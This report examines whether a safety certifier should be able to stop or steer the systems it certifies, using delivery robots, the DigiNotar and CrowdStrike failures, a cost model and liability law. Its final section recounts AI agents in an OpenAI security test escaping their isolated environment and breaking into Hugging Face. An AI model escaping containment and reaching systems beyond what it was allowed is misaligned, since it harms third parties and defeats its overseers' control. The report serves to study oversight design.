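# Whether a safety certifier should be able to control the systems it certifies

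## What a certificate does, and what a control channel adds

In safety certification, an independent body examines a product, system or organisation against stated requirements and then issues a statement that it meets them. With an ordinary product, the certifier's role ends there, or when it later withdraws the statement. A body that has certified a kettle, for example, cannot switch it off. Autonomous systems, meaning machines and programs that act for long stretches without a person directing them, can be different. Many stay connected to a network while they run, and whoever holds the right credentials may be able to use that connection to slow them, steer them or shut them down. A designer therefore has to decide whether the body that certifies the system should also have a means of stopping the system.

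Delivery robots on city pavements show why the answer matters. Serve Robotics, a Californian company, has 2,000 of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026), the robots work mostly alone and call a remote pilot or a street crew only when they get stuck or somebody attacks them. Nobody walks beside them to notice a fault. Faults can also affect several robots at once. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes how a group of robots from a rival company, Coco, rerouted at the same moment and blocked a pavement. Coco blamed a "deployment error", and the episode ended with an apology. The power to stop such a fleet remotely could end a more dangerous fault within seconds, but if that power were misused or used by mistake, it would reach every robot just as fast.

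### Attestation and certification

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines the terms that testers, inspectors and certifiers use. Attestation means issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that something fulfils specified requirements. When a maker attests to its own work, this is called declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party, someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A purchaser who audits a supplier is therefore not a certifier. The statement conveys an assurance, but this does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

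After a certifier issues its statement, surveillance means repeating the assessment to keep the statement valid. Suspension means temporarily restricting the statement, and withdrawal means the issuing body revokes it. In each case the certifier acts on its own statement, so under these definitions suspending a robot's certificate does nothing to the robot. The definitions don't rule out a stop button held by the certifier, but they don't include one, so a designer who provides one is adding something to certification.

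In this report, a certificate is a signed attestation that names the certified system, the requirements, the conditions of use and the dates of validity. A certifier withdraws a certificate by declaring, before its expiry date, that it no longer holds; in computing, this is called revocation. "Attestation" also has a narrower meaning in computing, where it refers to signed evidence about the state of a machine. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of attestation, too, as a way of informing, one that "discloses rather than defeats" attacks.

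### Why anyone wants a certificate

People who deal with a system usually know less about it than the people who built it or run it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses a simple model of a used-car market to show that such a gap can stop trade entirely. Quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could benefit both sides. But only the owner knows x. At a price p, owners offer only cars whose quality is below p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer who understands this values a car from that pool at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody trades. If a trusted outsider could reveal x for each car, any price between x and 1.5x would benefit both sides.

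Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates of skill among the institutions that counteract the problem. Stahl and Strausz (2017) trace the demand for independent certifiers to the same problem, that sellers know the quality of their goods but cannot credibly convey it.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to AI systems using two terms from the literature. A credence attribute becomes apparent only after many observations; how often a delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp would be one. A Potemkin attribute can never be observed from outside, such as whether the operator tested last night's software before installing it. A passer-by can judge neither, and a city hall may lack even more basic information. Councillors in Glendale, California, did not at first know which company was supplying the robots on their streets,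 according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*.

A certifier that only provides information is no use unless its certificates are accurate. Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessment continue after the first certificate, that independent assessors gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and that applicants face consequences for failing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe as an example of what happens without such measures. The company certified the privacy practices of websites, often without checking them, and the researcher Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

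### Friedman's three levels

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, distinguished "three different levels of control" that a government may apply to an occupation. Under registration, anyone who practises must enter their name on an official list, and the authority may not turn anyone away. Friedman's example is the taxi driver, whom a robbed passenger can identify by the number in the cab. Under certification, the authority may vouch for a person's skill but may not stop anyone else from doing the work. In most American states then, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, anyone who practises without the authority's permission risks a fine or jail.

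Friedman thought private bodies could do most certifying, and he found it hard to see any case in which licensing was justified and certification was not enough. He argued that people who cannot judge a physician or a plumber should be given the information, and that if they then choose someone without a certificate, that is their business. Certification also limits how much a trade gains by restricting entry. When certified members keep too many newcomers out, their prices rise and customers turn to the uncertified, which licensing would prevent. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, reached a compatible result with a formal model. It showed that a market with a lemons problem may or may not gain from a minimum quality standard, so unequal information alone cannot justify such a standard or a licensing rule.

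Friedman also wrote that the members of a trade would inevitably press to turn registration into certification and certification into licensing. Lehigh University reported in 2018 that the share of the American labour force needing a licence had grown from about 5 percent in his day to 30 percent. That fits his prediction, although the two figures do not show how many occupations were certified before they were licensed.

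Friedman did allow an argument for licensing, based on "neighborhood effects", that applies to machines in public places. These effects are harms to people outside the bargain, as when an incompetent physician starts an epidemic. In March 2026 two delivery robots, one of Serve's and one of Coco's, smashed glass bus shelters within a week of each other, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* (2026). Coco called its crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries, but a person waiting for a bus has not chosen the robot and will not have looked up its certificate. The information in a certificate protects that person only if somebody else acts on it. This is a reason for some party to have the power to forbid a robot's use, though it does not show that the party should be the certifier.

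A document's name also doesn't determine which level applies. South Korea's "Outdoor Mobile Robot Operational Safety Certification" is a licence in Friedman's terms, because a delivery robot must have it before it may use the pavement, as Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reported in June 2026. A certified robot has the legal status of a pedestrian. To be certified, it must pass all 16 items of a test, including speed control, emergency stop and obstacle detection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*.

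None of his three levels gives an official direct control over what the practitioner does. An unlicensed surgeon may go to prison, but no official can remotely stop the surgeon's hand during an operation. A control channel, meaning any path by which an outside party can change what a running system does, makes that kind of intervention possible with a machine. It goes beyond licensing because it can work without the operator's obedience and without a court.

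### Four parties and 500 robots

The certifier issues and withdraws certificates and is independent of the maker and operator. The operator runs the certified system and is responsible for its day-to-day behaviour. A relying party is a person, machine or institution that checks a certificate and uses it to decide what to do. The public authority (a council, a ministry, the police) makes and enforces the rules for the place where the system runs.

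South Korea keeps most of these roles separate. A ministry designates the certifying bodies, and the operator Woowa Brothers obtained the certificate for its robot Dilly in July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. The governing Act has separate articles on revoking the certificate and on the duty to buy insurance, according to the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute. American cities have tended to act directly. Glendale imposed a moratorium, the Los Angeles Times reported, and Chicago's robots run under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

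Suppose an operator runs 500 delivery robots in one city, roughly the number that Serve has in Los Angeles. An outside certifier has tested the robots and issued each one a certificate. One of the relying parties is the lift controller in an office block. When a robot arrives with a delivery, the controller checks its certificate and opens the lift doors if the certificate is valid.

To do this, the controller stores the certifier's public key, a published number that lets anyone check the certifier's signatures but not forge them. A public key that a relying party already holds and trusts, so that it can check signatures without asking anyone, is called a trust anchor. The building's owner also chooses two settings. The first is the freshness limit, the maximum age of status information that the controller will accept, perhaps one day. The second determines what happens when the controller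 cannot complete the check, for instance because the network is down. A fail-open controller lets the robot in anyway, and a fail-closed controller leaves it in the lobby. A robot on the street needs a safe state, the condition a system enters when it must stop. For these robots, it is a parking spot at the edge of the pavement, clear of doors and kerb ramps.

### From publishing a status to stopping the machine

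Suppose that a software update leaves the robots unable to detect glass. What the certifier can do about it depends on the powers that the design gives it. From weakest to strongest, they are these:

1. Publish status. The certifier announces that it has withdrawn the certificates. The lift controller keeps its doors shut, and the robots carry on along the pavement until the operator recalls them or the city orders them off.
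2. Receive telemetry, the running reports that a machine sends about its speed, faults and software version. The certifier may now learn of the glass problem within hours, where otherwise it might have waited for the next inspection.
3. Refuse renewal. The certifier lets the current certificates run out and issues no new ones.
4. Restrict functions. The certifier sends a command that caps the robots' speed or keeps them off streets with bus shelters.
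5. Stop the system. The certifier sends a command and all 500 robots halt, in their safe state if the designers did their work well and in the middle of a crossing if they did not.

Publishing a status and receiving telemetry are information. Restricting functions and stopping the system are control. Telemetry needs a second look in any real design, because a link that carries reports out may also carry settings or software in, and then the certifier has a control channel whatever the contract calls it. (The dispute over tracking AI chips turns on a similar worry.)

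Two labels, neither of them an established term, distinguish the designs. In informational certification, the certifier records and signals status and has no control channel. In control certification, the certifier can also restrict, disable or steer the running system. Chan and colleagues draw a similar boundary, under different names, for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online. They list certification (making, checking and revoking claims about an agent) separately from "oversight layers", which let a user or someone else intervene in what the agent does.

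Refusing renewal is the contested case because the certifier does the same thing in every design, which is to issue nothing, but the consequences differ enormously. If only one lift controller and a handful of shops rely on certificates, the operator loses a few customers. If every building in the city checks them, the robots can still drive about but have nowhere to deliver. Chan and colleagues count this pressure among the uses of certification, since restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. If the law requires a current certificate to use the pavement, the operator must take all 500 robots off the street.

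A choice of certifiers would reduce the harm, but perhaps not by much. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a working paper from the University of Southern California, describes mature certification markets as converging on "a handful of providers". The constraint Friedman described may also fail, because customers cannot switch to uncertified robots that no building will admit.

In each of these cases, a building owner, a public authority or the operator has to act before anything changes for the robots, and each could act differently, though sometimes only by breaking the law. The certifier has influence, possibly a great deal of it, but no direct access to the robots. It therefore has no control channel, which is defined by the path to the robots rather than the effects on them. Someone who judges by effects could reasonably call this influence control.

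That changes if the maker builds the check into the robot itself, so that the motors cut out when the certificate expires. The certifier can then stop the robots by not renewing their certificates, without anyone else having to act. The delay is up to thirty days if certificates last thirty days, and up to an hour if they last an hour. If the operator can switch the check off, the robots stop only because the operator lets them. If it cannot, refusing renewal is a control channel, and a certifier that holds it is practising control certification even if it never sends a command.

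## The case against giving the certifier control

If a certifier can stop 500 robots by sending a command, the robots need a way to verify that the command came from the certifier, usually a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can also stop the robots, and an employee of the certifier can stop them by mistake. This security argument has more evidence behind it than the other arguments against control, which concern the certifier's independence, its legal liability and possible pressure from governments.

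### One channel into every fleet

An attacker could reach more robots through a certifier's control channel than through the remote link an operator already has. The operator's link leads only to its own fleet, while a certifier with ten clients has a path into ten fleets. If a few providers came to certify most robots, as *Intermediaries Revisited* would suggest, an attacker with one stolen key could stop most of the robots in a country.

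The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar is a useful baseline for the harm a compromised certifier can do without control over the systems that rely on it. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites, but it did not control how browsers handled them. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch interior ministry, traced the intruder's progress. The intruder got into the outer network on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all eight of those servers, and investigators found 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed a certificate for google.com,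 which an attacker used for weeks to pose as Google to about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, and may have used to collect their passwords.

But the intruder gained only the ability to make false statements. DigiNotar could not switch off websites, so the intruder could not steal that power. Similarly, someone who stole the robot certifier's signing key could get an untested robot past the lift controller, but could not halt a robot on the pavement.

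The episode shows that informational certification can also cause widespread disruption, even though the certifier has no control over the systems. Nobody could reliably tell the false certificates from the genuine ones, so all the certificates from the affected servers had to be revoked, including some that Dutch government services depended on. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports the resulting disruption. DigiNotar itself went bankrupt, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But in this case people chose the disruption and had some chance to plan it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues wrote that the effect of revoking a certificate varied with its use, and somebody had to assess each case. There would have been no time for this if a thief had been able to order the systems to stop.

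The break-in also shows why a stop key is hard to protect. To sign a false certificate, the intruder needed a private key that was active in a special hardware module, and staff activated the keys with smartcards. DigiNotar reportedly kept one of those cards in a vault for the whole period, which would have put the keys it activated out of the intruder's reach. A certifier that signs certificates once a month can keep its key in a vault the rest of the time. If it promises to stop a fleet within seconds, it needs a key that is ready day and night. (The difference is one of degree. Some of DigiNotar's servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which also takes an active key, so a certifier that publishes its status information often has some of the same exposure.)

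The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows what a mistake can do when a protective company has privileged access. CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects and blocks attacks on computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a program can see and stop nearly everything but a fault can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company sent out a file of new detection rules on 19 July. The rules had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never checked it. One of the new rules required that check, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

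Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services, and the outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

The faulty CrowdStrike file held configuration data, not a command to stop anything. A certifier that could only cap the robots' speed could halt the fleet in the same way, by sending a badly formed speed limit. Certification didn't prevent the failure either. CrowdStrike had put each release of the software through a Microsoft certification programme with the rule files current at the time, but the faulty file came later. A certifier with a control channel could likewise change robots after certifying them.

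Better engineering could reduce this risk. CrowdStrike's access was far broader than a stop command needs, and the company had not been releasing such files in stages. Afterwards it began trying each one on a small group of machines before sending it more widely, and it gave customers more say over when to accept it. A certifier could introduce a new speed limit in the same way. But if an emergency stop reached ten robots now and the other 490 after an hour of observation, it would come too late for most of them. Letting the operator postpone the stop would also give control of it to the operator instead of the certifier.

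The security industry has not concluded that protective software should lose its power to intervene. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a preview, for selected partners, of tools that let security products run outside the kernel. But the Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told CIO Dive that a program in the kernel can end a malicious process before the process does anything, while a program outside detects it only afterwards and may be too slow. A security program is also easier for malware to disable when it has no more privilege than the malware. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, which is working with Microsoft on the change, expects some software to stay in the kernel and some to move out.

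A third case involves the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. It came with an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. Unitree or anyone else with a valid access key could use the service to take complete control of the robot, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice of the flaw from the security group AHA!. An intruder could also use the robot to get into the private network it was connected to. CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reported that all three versions of the Go1 had the service. Unitree cancelled the known key within two days of the public disclosure in March 2025, but it had been told in December 2023 of a suspected back door. AHA! still advised owners to disable the service, because Unitree could issue a new key at any time.

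The Go1 case is weaker evidence against a certifier's channel than it may look. Unitree had not told its customers about the service, whereas a certifier could document its channel and let outsiders test it. The flaw also received a moderate severity score, 6.1 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed a valid key. Leaving out the certifier's channel would remove only one of several risks, since robots can be open to attack without any such service. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a later flaw that could let an attack spread from one Unitree robot to the next over Bluetooth.

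Software engineers have turned the concern about shared failure into a design rule. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that supervises AI agents inside a company. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, the system refuses it, and a separate component records the attempt. The recorder "must not be able to deny" actions, because a bug in the record-keeping might then block legitimate work. A certifier that observes and reports is in a similar position, and the same rule would bar it from stopping the systems it certifies.

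The rule still allows someone to have a stop button. The same system has a component that approves or refuses every action and checks a kill switch each time. If that component is unreachable, the agents have to stop, which Oswal and Cadeddu defend as the right behaviour for a security control. They give reasons for the design but no measured results. Their argument supports separating the observer from whoever does the stopping, which a city could do by giving the stop button to someone other than the certifier.

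### What the channel saves and what it costs

Whether the security risk is worth taking depends on how often the certifier would stop a dangerous robot that nobody else would have stopped. A simple comparison needs five quantities:

- q is the chance that a given robot turns dangerous in a year.
- s is the share of those cases that only the certifier would stop in time.
- h is the harm averted in each such case.
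- p is the chance in a year that the channel fails or somebody abuses it, so that every robot stops wrongly.
- c is the cost of a wrongful stop for each robot.

For a fleet of N robots, the channel prevents average losses of N × q × s × h a year and causes average losses of p × N × c. N cancels, so the channel reduces losses on average when q × s × h is greater than p × c.

An example with invented figures shows how the channel's benefits and costs can be compared. If one robot in a hundred turns dangerous each year, only the certifier could stop it in time in 5 percent of those cases, and each such stop averts $20,000 of harm, the channel saves 0.01 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $10 per robot per year. If the channel fails or is abused once in fifty years, and the resulting wrongful stop costs $400 per robot in lost deliveries and recovery work, the channel costs 0.02 × $400, or $8 per robot per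 year. This excludes the cost of building and running the channel.

| Robots | Average yearly saving | Average yearly cost | Cost of one wrongful stop of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| 5,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $2 million |
| 50,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $20 million |

The channel pays for itself at every size, but only narrowly. If the operator got better at stopping its own robots, so that the certifier was needed in 3 percent of cases instead of 5, the saving would fall to $6 and the channel would no longer pay for itself. Nor would it pay for itself if it failed once in thirty years instead of once in fifty.

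The last column quantifies the common-failure argument. A city might accept a channel that saves a little on average and still refuse to risk losing every delivery robot in one morning. The cancellation also assumes that p and c stay the same as the fleet grows, but both probably rise. A criminal who seizes the channel can demand a ransom of roughly what the stoppage would cost, up to $200,000 for the small fleet and $20 million for the large one. The larger ransom justifies spending more on a break-in, so p rises. The cost per robot rises too, because a street crew might reach one stranded robot within the hour, but if 500 are stranded at once, some will block the pavement for days.

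Worst cases also count in favour of the channel, because a bad software update, like the one that left the robots unable to detect glass, can make the entire fleet dangerous at once. On the invented figures, if the operator failed to act and each of the 500 robots did $20,000 of harm, the total would be $10 million, fifty times the cost of wrongly stopping them all. Anyone who fears rare disasters has to weigh both the harm the channel could cause and the harm it could prevent.

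The result changes sharply if the channel can steer the robots as well as stop them. Somebody who misused it could drive them into people, and each robot could then do $20,000 of harm instead of losing $400 of business. If that happened even once in 2,000 years, the average cost would be $10 per robot per year, which is everything the channel was saving. The case against letting a certifier steer the robots is therefore far stronger than the case against letting it stop them. Some machines also can't stop safely just anywhere. Wrongly stopping a drone in flight might do as much damage as the accident the channel was meant to prevent.

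The hardest quantity to estimate is s, the share of cases in which only the certifier would act in time, and the channel itself may change it. An operator who knows that the certifier is watching may spend less on monitoring, and s could soon rise to 10 percent. The formula would then count as a benefit the averting of harm that the channel had helped to create. The saving also depends on the channel working when somebody needs it. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a checking component in their own system checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A stop command that the certifier rarely sends could be broken for much longer before anyone noticed.

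### A certifier that judges its own work

Suppose the certifier sends a stop command, a robot halts in the middle of a crossing, and a cyclist rides into it. Somebody then has to decide whether that type of robot should keep its certificate. The robot may have failed to reach its safe state, or the certifier may have sent the command at the wrong moment or without good reason. If the certifier decides, it is investigating an accident that it may have caused, and it has an interest in finding fault with the robot. It has a similar conflict if it saw a danger and did nothing, because withdrawing the certificate afterwards would amount to admitting that it should have acted sooner.

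ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, which accredits certifiers, reproduces its clauses. Under the standard, a certifier may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain a product it certifies, or design, implement, operate or maintain a process it certifies. A similar ban applies to services. The certifier must also keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its own activities, and be able to show how it removes or reduces them.

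None of these clauses mentions a stop button, and whether they rule one out depends on the details. A certifier that wrote the stop software and had it built into the robots would have designed part of the product, which looks like a clear breach. If it regularly adjusted the robots' settings, it would come close to maintaining them. Sending one emergency command through equipment that somebody else had designed and installed is harder to fit under any of the banned activities. The answer could also depend on whether the certificate covers the robot or the delivery operation, because "operator" appears in the list for processes but not in the list for products. If the clauses don't ban the stop channel, a certifier might argue that the channel is a risk to its impartiality that it can manage.

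Still, the standard is written for a certifier whose power is limited to the certificate. It requires the certifier to control the "ownership, use and display" of certificates and marks. When the certifier withdraws a certificate, the client itself must stop advertising the certification and take any other steps the scheme requires, such as returning the documents. The wording may change soon, because the German standards institute, DIN (2026), lists a final draft of a comprehensively revised edition.

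A current example of a possible conflict of interest is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors who collect the rest of the evidence. Zeltser compares this with credit rating before 2008, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated and inflated ratings contributed to the financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss.

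The founders have a point that could also apply to a certifier with a stop button, since a body that has to deal with dangerous robots has a reason to certify them carefully. But while an insurer loses money if it certifies a bad agent, a certifier that mishandles a stop loses money if it admits the mistake. It may also be the only party that knows exactly what it sent and when.

An independent record would help with that. Oswal and Cadeddu's system signs every decision and links it to the ones before, so that a customer can export the records and check them with a separate tool. They concede that someone with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history, and that only a person who held an earlier copy could prove it. At DigiNotar, the logs were generally on the same servers that the intruder had taken over. The intruder tampered with them, so investigators could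 conclude nothing from the absence of suspicious entries. Somebody else would have to keep the log of a certifier's commands, and another body would have to judge the accidents. That could make intervention compatible with independence, but it would require a second certifier to watch the first.

### Who pays when a stop goes wrong

A control channel might expose a certifier to another kind of liability by bringing it under rules written for manufacturers. Certifiers can already face claims without one. For example, a person injured by a robot might argue that the certifier tested the robot carelessly, though whether the claim succeeds depends on national law. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to have insurance or reserves for the liabilities that arise from their work.

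The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was at fault. The new rules treat software as a product and will apply to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, according to a summary from the European Parliament. Courts have therefore not yet been able to apply them to a certifier that can stop a robot.

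Under the directive, how long a manufacturer stays responsible depends on its control. Ordinarily a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect appeared only after the product went on sale. The defence fails if the defect came from software, an update, a missing update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control, according to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*. Because this rule concerns the manufacturer's control, a certifier would probably not become a manufacturer merely by holding a stop key. It might still become liable in less direct ways.

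A certifier could become liable for a robot by supplying part of it. The maker of a software component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and each may have to pay the victim in full, so a certifier that wrote the robots' stop software could be liable if the software failed. A certifier could also become liable by changing the robot. According to EUbusiness, a company that upgrades a product outside the original manufacturer's control should be liable for the result. Sending a single stop command doesn't change the robot, but a certifier that installed a new speed limiter would find it much harder to defend itself in court if the limiter made robots roll backwards down kerb ramps.

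The certifier's channel might also count as a connected service. The recitals to the European Commission's original proposal, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, give the example of live traffic data for a navigation system, and treat such a service as a component when the manufacturer controls it. If the manufacturer had agreed to connect the certifier's stop service, a court might hold the manufacturer responsible for what the certifier did through it, and the manufacturer would presumably try to recover any compensation it paid from the certifier. If a city had forced the manufacturer to connect the service, it would be harder to argue that the manufacturer controlled it. The injured person might then have to rely on national law, under which the directive still allows claims based on contract, warranty or fault.

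Many wrongful stops would injure nobody. The directive deals with damage to natural persons, so a delivery company that lost a day's income would have to rely on its contract with the certifier, which could cap the certifier's liability. The certifier has no contract with pedestrians, and the most serious claim against it may come from one of them, after an accident in which it had seen the fault in the robot's telemetry, had the power to stop the robot and waited. A certifier without the channel could still face criticism for withdrawing a certificate too late, but not for failing to stop the robot.

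All this is a reason for caution more than a decisive objection. Insurers may be willing to cover the risk, and fear of paying damages could make a certifier more careful. But the insurance would have to cover a single command that stops every client's robots at once. With 50,000 robots, that would cost $20 million even on the modest figures above, and a small certifier might not find an insurer willing to cover it. A certifier that fears being sued both for stopping robots wrongly and for failing to stop them may also end up making its safety decisions on its lawyers' advice.

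### Pressure on whoever holds the switch

A government or court can order a certifier to use a control channel, and a criminal might force it to by threatening its staff. If the certifier has no channel, it can truthfully say that it cannot comply.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how much suspicion even an alleged ability to disable or alter a system can attract. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's usage policies forbid using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The Verge Today's *The Pentagon filed a rebuttal to Anthropic's lawsuit* (2026) describes a court filing in which the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might try to disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if it believed that someone was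 crossing its red lines, which the Pentagon considered an unacceptable risk to national security.

Anthropic replied on 22 April 2026, in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). It said it had no access after deployment and no kill switch (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). It added that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them.

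The Pentagon treated a switch in a supplier's hands as a danger, and Anthropic defended itself by denying that it had one. A robot certifier with clients in several countries could expect the same suspicion from any government that did not trust the certifier's home country. Nvidia has objected to kill switches in AI chips, partly because of who might come to use them. The Pentagon's stated fear, however, was that Anthropic would act on its own principles, and the filings do not show anyone ordering the company to use a switch, so the case is not an example of coercion.

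In 2011, the Dutch state gained authority inside DigiNotar, a private company that certified websites, less than a week after a fraudulent google.com certificate issued by the company became public. On 3 September, an operational director acting for the state took up a post there with a power of attorney from the board. The state had good reason to step in, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues record no misuse of the position. But if DigiNotar had been able to shut down the websites it certified, the director could have used that power too.

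Even without the channel, an official can press a certifier to withdraw certificates, which would take the robots off the street wherever certification is compulsory. Officials can also go directly to the operator, which has its own remote link. Some such orders are justified. If a fleet is injuring people and its operator won't act, most residents would want a court to be able to have it stopped. But the certifier's channel would let a government stop the robots of ten operators with one order to the certifier, possibly before any of the ten had heard of it. Without the channel, the government would have to give its order to each operator, and any of them could challenge it in court.

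## The case for giving the certifier control, and the replies

Withdrawing a certificate protects nobody until somebody reads the notice and acts on it. People who want certifiers to be able to shut systems down argue that some dangers spread too fast for a notice to help, that some operators will ignore it, and that in some places nobody checks certificates. They can add that a valid certificate may not cover the hazard that is about to cause an accident.

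American politicians have made a similar case about AI models. In November 2026, California's governor published recommendations for an emergency shutdown power. The governor's office warned that "without strict checks and authority to act when required", dangerous incidents could become more frequent and people could lose control of the technology (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A stalled federal bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems down (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build*, 2026). Both proposals would give the power to a government, but the reasons for them could also support giving it to a certifier.

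### Speed, and the Hugging Face break-in

Suppose the certifier learns that the delivery robots can no longer detect glass. If it withdraws their certificates, the robots on the pavement will keep operating, and a lift controller that accepts day-old status information may keep admitting them for another day. If the certifier could send a stop command, the whole fleet could be in its safe state within a minute.

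The obvious reply is that the certifier can phone the operator, whose link to the robots is just as fast, so a control channel saves time only if the operator is slow to answer. It also would have saved no time before nine o'clock, because the certifier did not yet know about the fault.

A break-in in July 2026 shows how long each of these delays can be. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents eventually took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's subsequent technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last column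 is an estimate of what a stop could have achieved.

| Date | What happened | What a stop could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that stopping it was not required. | Ended that test, but not later ones |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and began repairs. | Prevented the break-in, if the tests had stayed off |
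| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. | Prevented the break-in |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet. | Prevented the break-in |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Cut the break-in short |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it. | Nothing for Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. | Limited further damage to OpenAI's own systems |
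| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the likely source. | The same |

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The alert that made OpenAI act came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The alert came 199 hours into this 205-hour delay, so a certifier that received it and stopped the tests instantly would have shortened the delay by less than 3 percent. The remaining hours mattered to OpenAI, because the agents were gaining further access to its own systems while staff investigated, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged.

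While the attack was under way, nobody had all the information needed to order a stop. Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know whose model was behind it, and OpenAI, which was running the models, did not know that they were attacking anyone. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

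A certifier would have needed both pieces of information by 11 July or very soon after. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what anyone ordering a shutdown has to find out, including where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that mechanism. A certifier that could stop every major AI model but had only Hugging Face's report to go on would have had to stop all of them or none.

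The earlier dates are better evidence for outside control. On 27 June OpenAI already had an alert and could have stopped the test, but its staff decided not to. On 5 July they found a much more serious problem, and the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An outside body with the same alerts might have insisted that the tests stay off until somebody could explain what the agents were doing. Or it might have agreed with OpenAI's staff, who had investigated the alert and knew the systems better.

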